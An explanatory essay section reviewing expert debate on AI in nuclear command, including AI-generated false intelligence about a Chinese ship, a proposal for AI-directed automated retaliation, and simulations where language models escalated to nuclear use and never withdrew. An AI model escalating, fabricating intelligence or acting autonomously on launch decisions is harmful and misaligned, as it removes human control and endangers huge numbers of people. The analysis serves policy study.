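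## Where other experts agree and disagree with Bell

Most specialists who write about AI and nuclear weapons share Bell's view that a person should decide whether to launch. They differ over how much it helps to promise this and how much AI to allow in the steps before the decision. Two writers have suggested letting a machine order retaliation, which Bell's red line rules out. All of these specialists discuss the policy rather than Bell herself, and she does not appear to have replied to any of them in print.

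### Critics who think the promise misses the main danger

Within three weeks of the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) warned in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that promises of human control might offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Even when a person still gives the order, AI can report false information confidently, its users often can't trace how it reached a conclusion, and an adversary might tamper with it. Operators may also trust it too much, or distrust it and hesitate when speed matters.

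Saltini and Pan would rather limit the risk itself, as regulators do for nuclear power stations. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a reactor's chance of a large radioactive release should be less than one in a million per year. Saltini and Pan suggest that governments could aim to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million per year. Engineers would estimate that risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to stop it.

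Suppose, using invented numbers, that warning software reports a nonexistent attack once in ten years, backup systems miss one such error in 1,000, officers miss one in 100 of the errors that reach them, and a president who receives the false report orders a launch one time in ten. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in ten million. If the officers come to trust the software and miss half the errors that reach them, the risk becomes fifty times higher, or one in 200,000, even though a human is in the loop in both cases.

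Real numbers are hard to find. Saltini and Pan admit that these methods handle human and organizational failings poorly, and human failings matter most in this example. They also accept that it may be impossible to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think that discovering this would show how little a promise alone guarantees.

Shanahan worries more about AI outside nuclear command, in conventional sensors, intelligence systems and the chatbots that staff use for analysis. Information from these systems could reach a president without anyone realizing that AI had shaped it. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

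Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, though not in nuclear command. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate the report. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials realized the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays CNN's account from four anonymous sources. People were in charge throughout and caught the mistake. But none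 of the nuclear promises covers a decision to board a ship, even if boarding it might start a war between two nuclear powers.

Accurate information can mislead too. In the Bulletin article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the war. In a separate group told it would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent did. When participants saw both strikes side by side, only 5.1 percent chose the larger one, but total support for a strike rose to 40 percent.

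The experiment did not involve AI, and it surveyed members of the public rather than a president with advisers. Still, it suggests that software that drafts a list of options could influence the choice without stating anything false. These arguments are Herbert Lin's and Slovic's, not Bell's, although Lin sits on the board that sets the Doomsday Clock.

### The case for more AI in nuclear command

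US Strategic Command wants AI mainly for speed. General Cotton saw potential for AI to automate data collection, streamline processing and share data with allies faster, according to Saltini and Pan. He also called for research into how errors might cascade from one AI model to another.

Sarah Mineiro, a space and defense specialist who once worked at the Pentagon, made a fuller case in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held two months after Lima. She warned the audience that she was probably exaggerating her position for the debate. She said AI already helps to process images and signals from missile-warning sensors, so nobody can keep it out of NC3 altogether. Like Hays, she argued that software could give people more time to decide. She said it could do this by identifying an incoming object and working out its flight path sooner, and that AI could also improve war games and planning.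 She opposed automated release of the weapons and doubted that generative AI should help devise a nuclear response.

Bell's opponent, Paul Scharre of CNAS, gave one of the better arguments for her side. He showed that US nuclear forces make mistakes by recalling that in 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without noticing. Chris Andrews, the discussant, said an automated alert might have been useful, and Scharre agreed that simple checks like this could help.

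Mineiro was less convincing on accountability. She said the person who makes the decision is responsible for it. But when the moderator asked whether investigators could always trace responsibility if AI had contributed to the information, she replied, "No. You would not."

Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that AI is less risky where mistakes would do little harm, people have time to review the output, someone can check it against known facts, and the rest of the system works without it. Using AI to predict missile part failures does well on these criteria. Using it to flag possible problems with staff who handle nuclear weapons, for people to review, might also do well. Using it to decide within minutes whether an attack is under way does badly on nearly all of them. These criteria could supply the test for choosing among uses that Bell's Geneva speech lacked,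 though she has not said whether she accepts them.

### The view that the danger is exaggerated

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against what its writer sees as a fixation on machines launching missiles. The writer argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to surrender the most important decision of their lives, and that dictators are even less likely to do so than elected leaders. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi, can order a launch.

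Militaries also have little need for AI in nuclear targeting. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, many of which they first had to find, but nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners chose long ago. The commentator cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, but the study covered only published requests, and a government would be unlikely to publish requests for its most secret nuclear projects.

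The commentator does think AI is making nuclear war more likely, through arms races, deception and weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. Boost-glide missiles, which maneuver on the way to their targets, could cut that time to under ten minutes. The commentator therefore recommends prioritizing limits on such missiles over "purely symbolic measures" about AI. These concerns are close to Bell's. She too worried about deepfakes, and the two dangers she named in Geneva were miscalculation and escalation, not a machine that decides to attack.

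### The proposal to automate retaliation

In 2025 Lin wrote that nobody had seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision, but Lowther and McGiffin came close in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond, perhaps six minutes at most. They warned that deterrence might fail if an adversary believed it could destroy American command before anyone responded.

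They considered three other remedies: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning, and new missiles near an adversary's borders to push it into arms control. All seemed costly or dangerous. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. They hedged, writing that the United States "may need" such a system and that the choice among the options was not their main concern.

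A defender could say that the president would still have made the decision, only earlier. Deciding in advance might just satisfy the Lima wording, but it breaks the three-power commitment, which also covers informing and executing the decision.

The military case for Lowther and McGiffin's system is weaker than it looks, because submarines at sea can already retaliate after a surprise attack. The system would help mainly if the attack killed or cut off everyone able to give the order to retaliate. Lin illustrates the risk with the false alarm of 1979, which a training tape caused. A realistic tape reproduces all the data that sensors would show in a real attack, so he thinks an AI that combined those data would almost certainly have treated the tape as a real attack. Lowther and McGiffin's system might then have launched missiles from their silos.

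### Would governments keep people in control anyway?

The AI Frontiers commentator thinks Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered anything else. The best counterexample is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to make sure it could retaliate if its leaders were dead. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it would detect a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. That kept a human in the loop, although most people would expect that human to be a national leader.

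Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation could help with blackmail. They surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, and others read that a computer would launch automatically if it detected NATO forces.

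When the threat was automated, the members of Parliament were nine percentage points more likely to favor backing down, and members of the public were 13 points more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out. But the politicians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, and many people in both groups did not change their minds. The survey shows that a government might gain something from building an automated system, which is enough to make a promise not to build one worth having. It can't predict what a British cabinet would do, let alone whether a Russian president would risk building such a system.

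The temptation would probably be greatest for a government that was losing a war or feared a strike on its leaders. The United States is in neither position, so it gives up little today by keeping its own promise. The promise may not have changed much inside the Pentagon either. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, as relayed by Futurism, that as far as his organization could tell, there was no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in NC3.

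Bell has not addressed the objection that the two presidents gave up nothing they wanted, but she has a partial answer. She valued China's promise partly as a step toward further talks, and on that view an easy promise is useful if it leads to a harder one.

### Would AI make nuclear warning more accurate?

Warning systems can report an attack that isn't happening or miss one that is. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that relying more on AI may increase the risks from both errors. Adjusting a program to catch every real attack usually means accepting more false alarms. Because real attacks are so rare, almost every alarm will be false, even with a very good program.

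Scharre's main objection was that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train the software on. A program might work well for years in peacetime, earn its users' trust, and fail in the first real crisis. He contrasted this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a warning of five American missiles in 1983. Petrov wondered why the United States would attack with only five, and he knew that the satellite system was new and might not work properly, so he reported a malfunction.

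Mineiro conceded the shortage of data, but she was mostly defending narrower tasks, such as classifying objects and calculating flight paths, for which missile tests and space launches provide real examples. Scharre accepted using AI to identify a mobile missile launcher in an image, but thought using it to predict a surprise attack would be "terrible". Both seem right on these points, because AI will probably reduce errors in recognizing what a sensor has seen but add new ones if officers use it to judge what an adversary intends.

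Experiments with language models mostly concern the adversary's intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

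The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The AI Frontiers commentator reports that the models used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, which would be 20 of the 21 games. But Payne describes strategic nuclear attacks as rare, so most of this use was presumably more limited.

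Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a time limit, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. This supports Scharre's concern, since a military that tested a model without time pressure could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

The study is much weaker evidence of how often a real command system would fail. The models played leaders, not advisers, and nobody in the Pentagon is proposing to give a model that role. The study included only 21 games, and no people played the same scenarios for comparison, though Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The design also included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. A LessWrong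 post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents never made an action milder and happened only once a game had reached the nuclear level. All three models are also now out of date.

Evidence on automation bias is thinner still. Scharre's example was the Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while its human operators were nominally in control. Shanahan expects the bias to grow under stress but gives no figures, and Lin's supporting references are articles from Forbes and the consultancy Deloitte. None of these sources includes data on how often trained warning officers accept a false alert from a machine, or whether they would be more skeptical of the same alert from a colleague. A military could measure this by feeding false alerts to crews in exercises, but it would probably keep the results secret. Until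 someone publishes such numbers, automation bias in nuclear command is a plausible danger of unknown size. The Chinese ship incident shows that an AI error can get far through a military organization before it is caught, but one case can't establish a rate, and the officials who stopped it may have had much more time than a missile warning would allow.

In her published remarks, Bell has not said whether she expects the benefits of AI in warning systems to outweigh the dangers, and she has not discussed the lack of training data or automation bias.

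### Can a promise build trust if nobody can check it?

Satellites can't check whether a country is keeping a promise about software. Lin argues that inspectors inside a command center would do little better, because they would have to examine the code actually in use, and a determined government could disguise what that code does. He concludes that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He calls the existing promises useful, but would rely more on each country restricting its own risky uses.

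This also counts against Saltini and Pan's alternative. A rival can at least understand what it means for a person to make the decision, but it would need to know the failure rates of another country's most secret systems to check that the risk of accidental launch is below one in ten million.

Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a ban on automated launch might be impossible to verify, but they want a legally binding one anyway. A public commitment would make cheating more damaging to a government if spies or intercepted messages exposed it, and governments could write the ban into domestic law. Shanahan adds that merely believing that a rival is reducing human control could be destabilizing. If so, a clear statement may calm people a little even without proof, if they have some other reason to believe it.

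The best such reason is that leaders want to keep control for themselves. That makes the promise more credible, but it also means the promise changes less. The critics therefore can't give both objections equal weight. Verification hardly matters if no leader would ever hand over the decision, but it becomes important if some would, because the promise could then change what they do. Perimeter suggests that some leaders might, at least in a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike.

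Bell defends arms control in general by arguing that even a broken agreement exposes an adversary's intentions. That argument helps here only if someone notices the violation, and she has not explained how anyone would verify human control. Lin's objection does not apply to the Failsafe review, which Bell supports, because in that review the United States examines its own systems.
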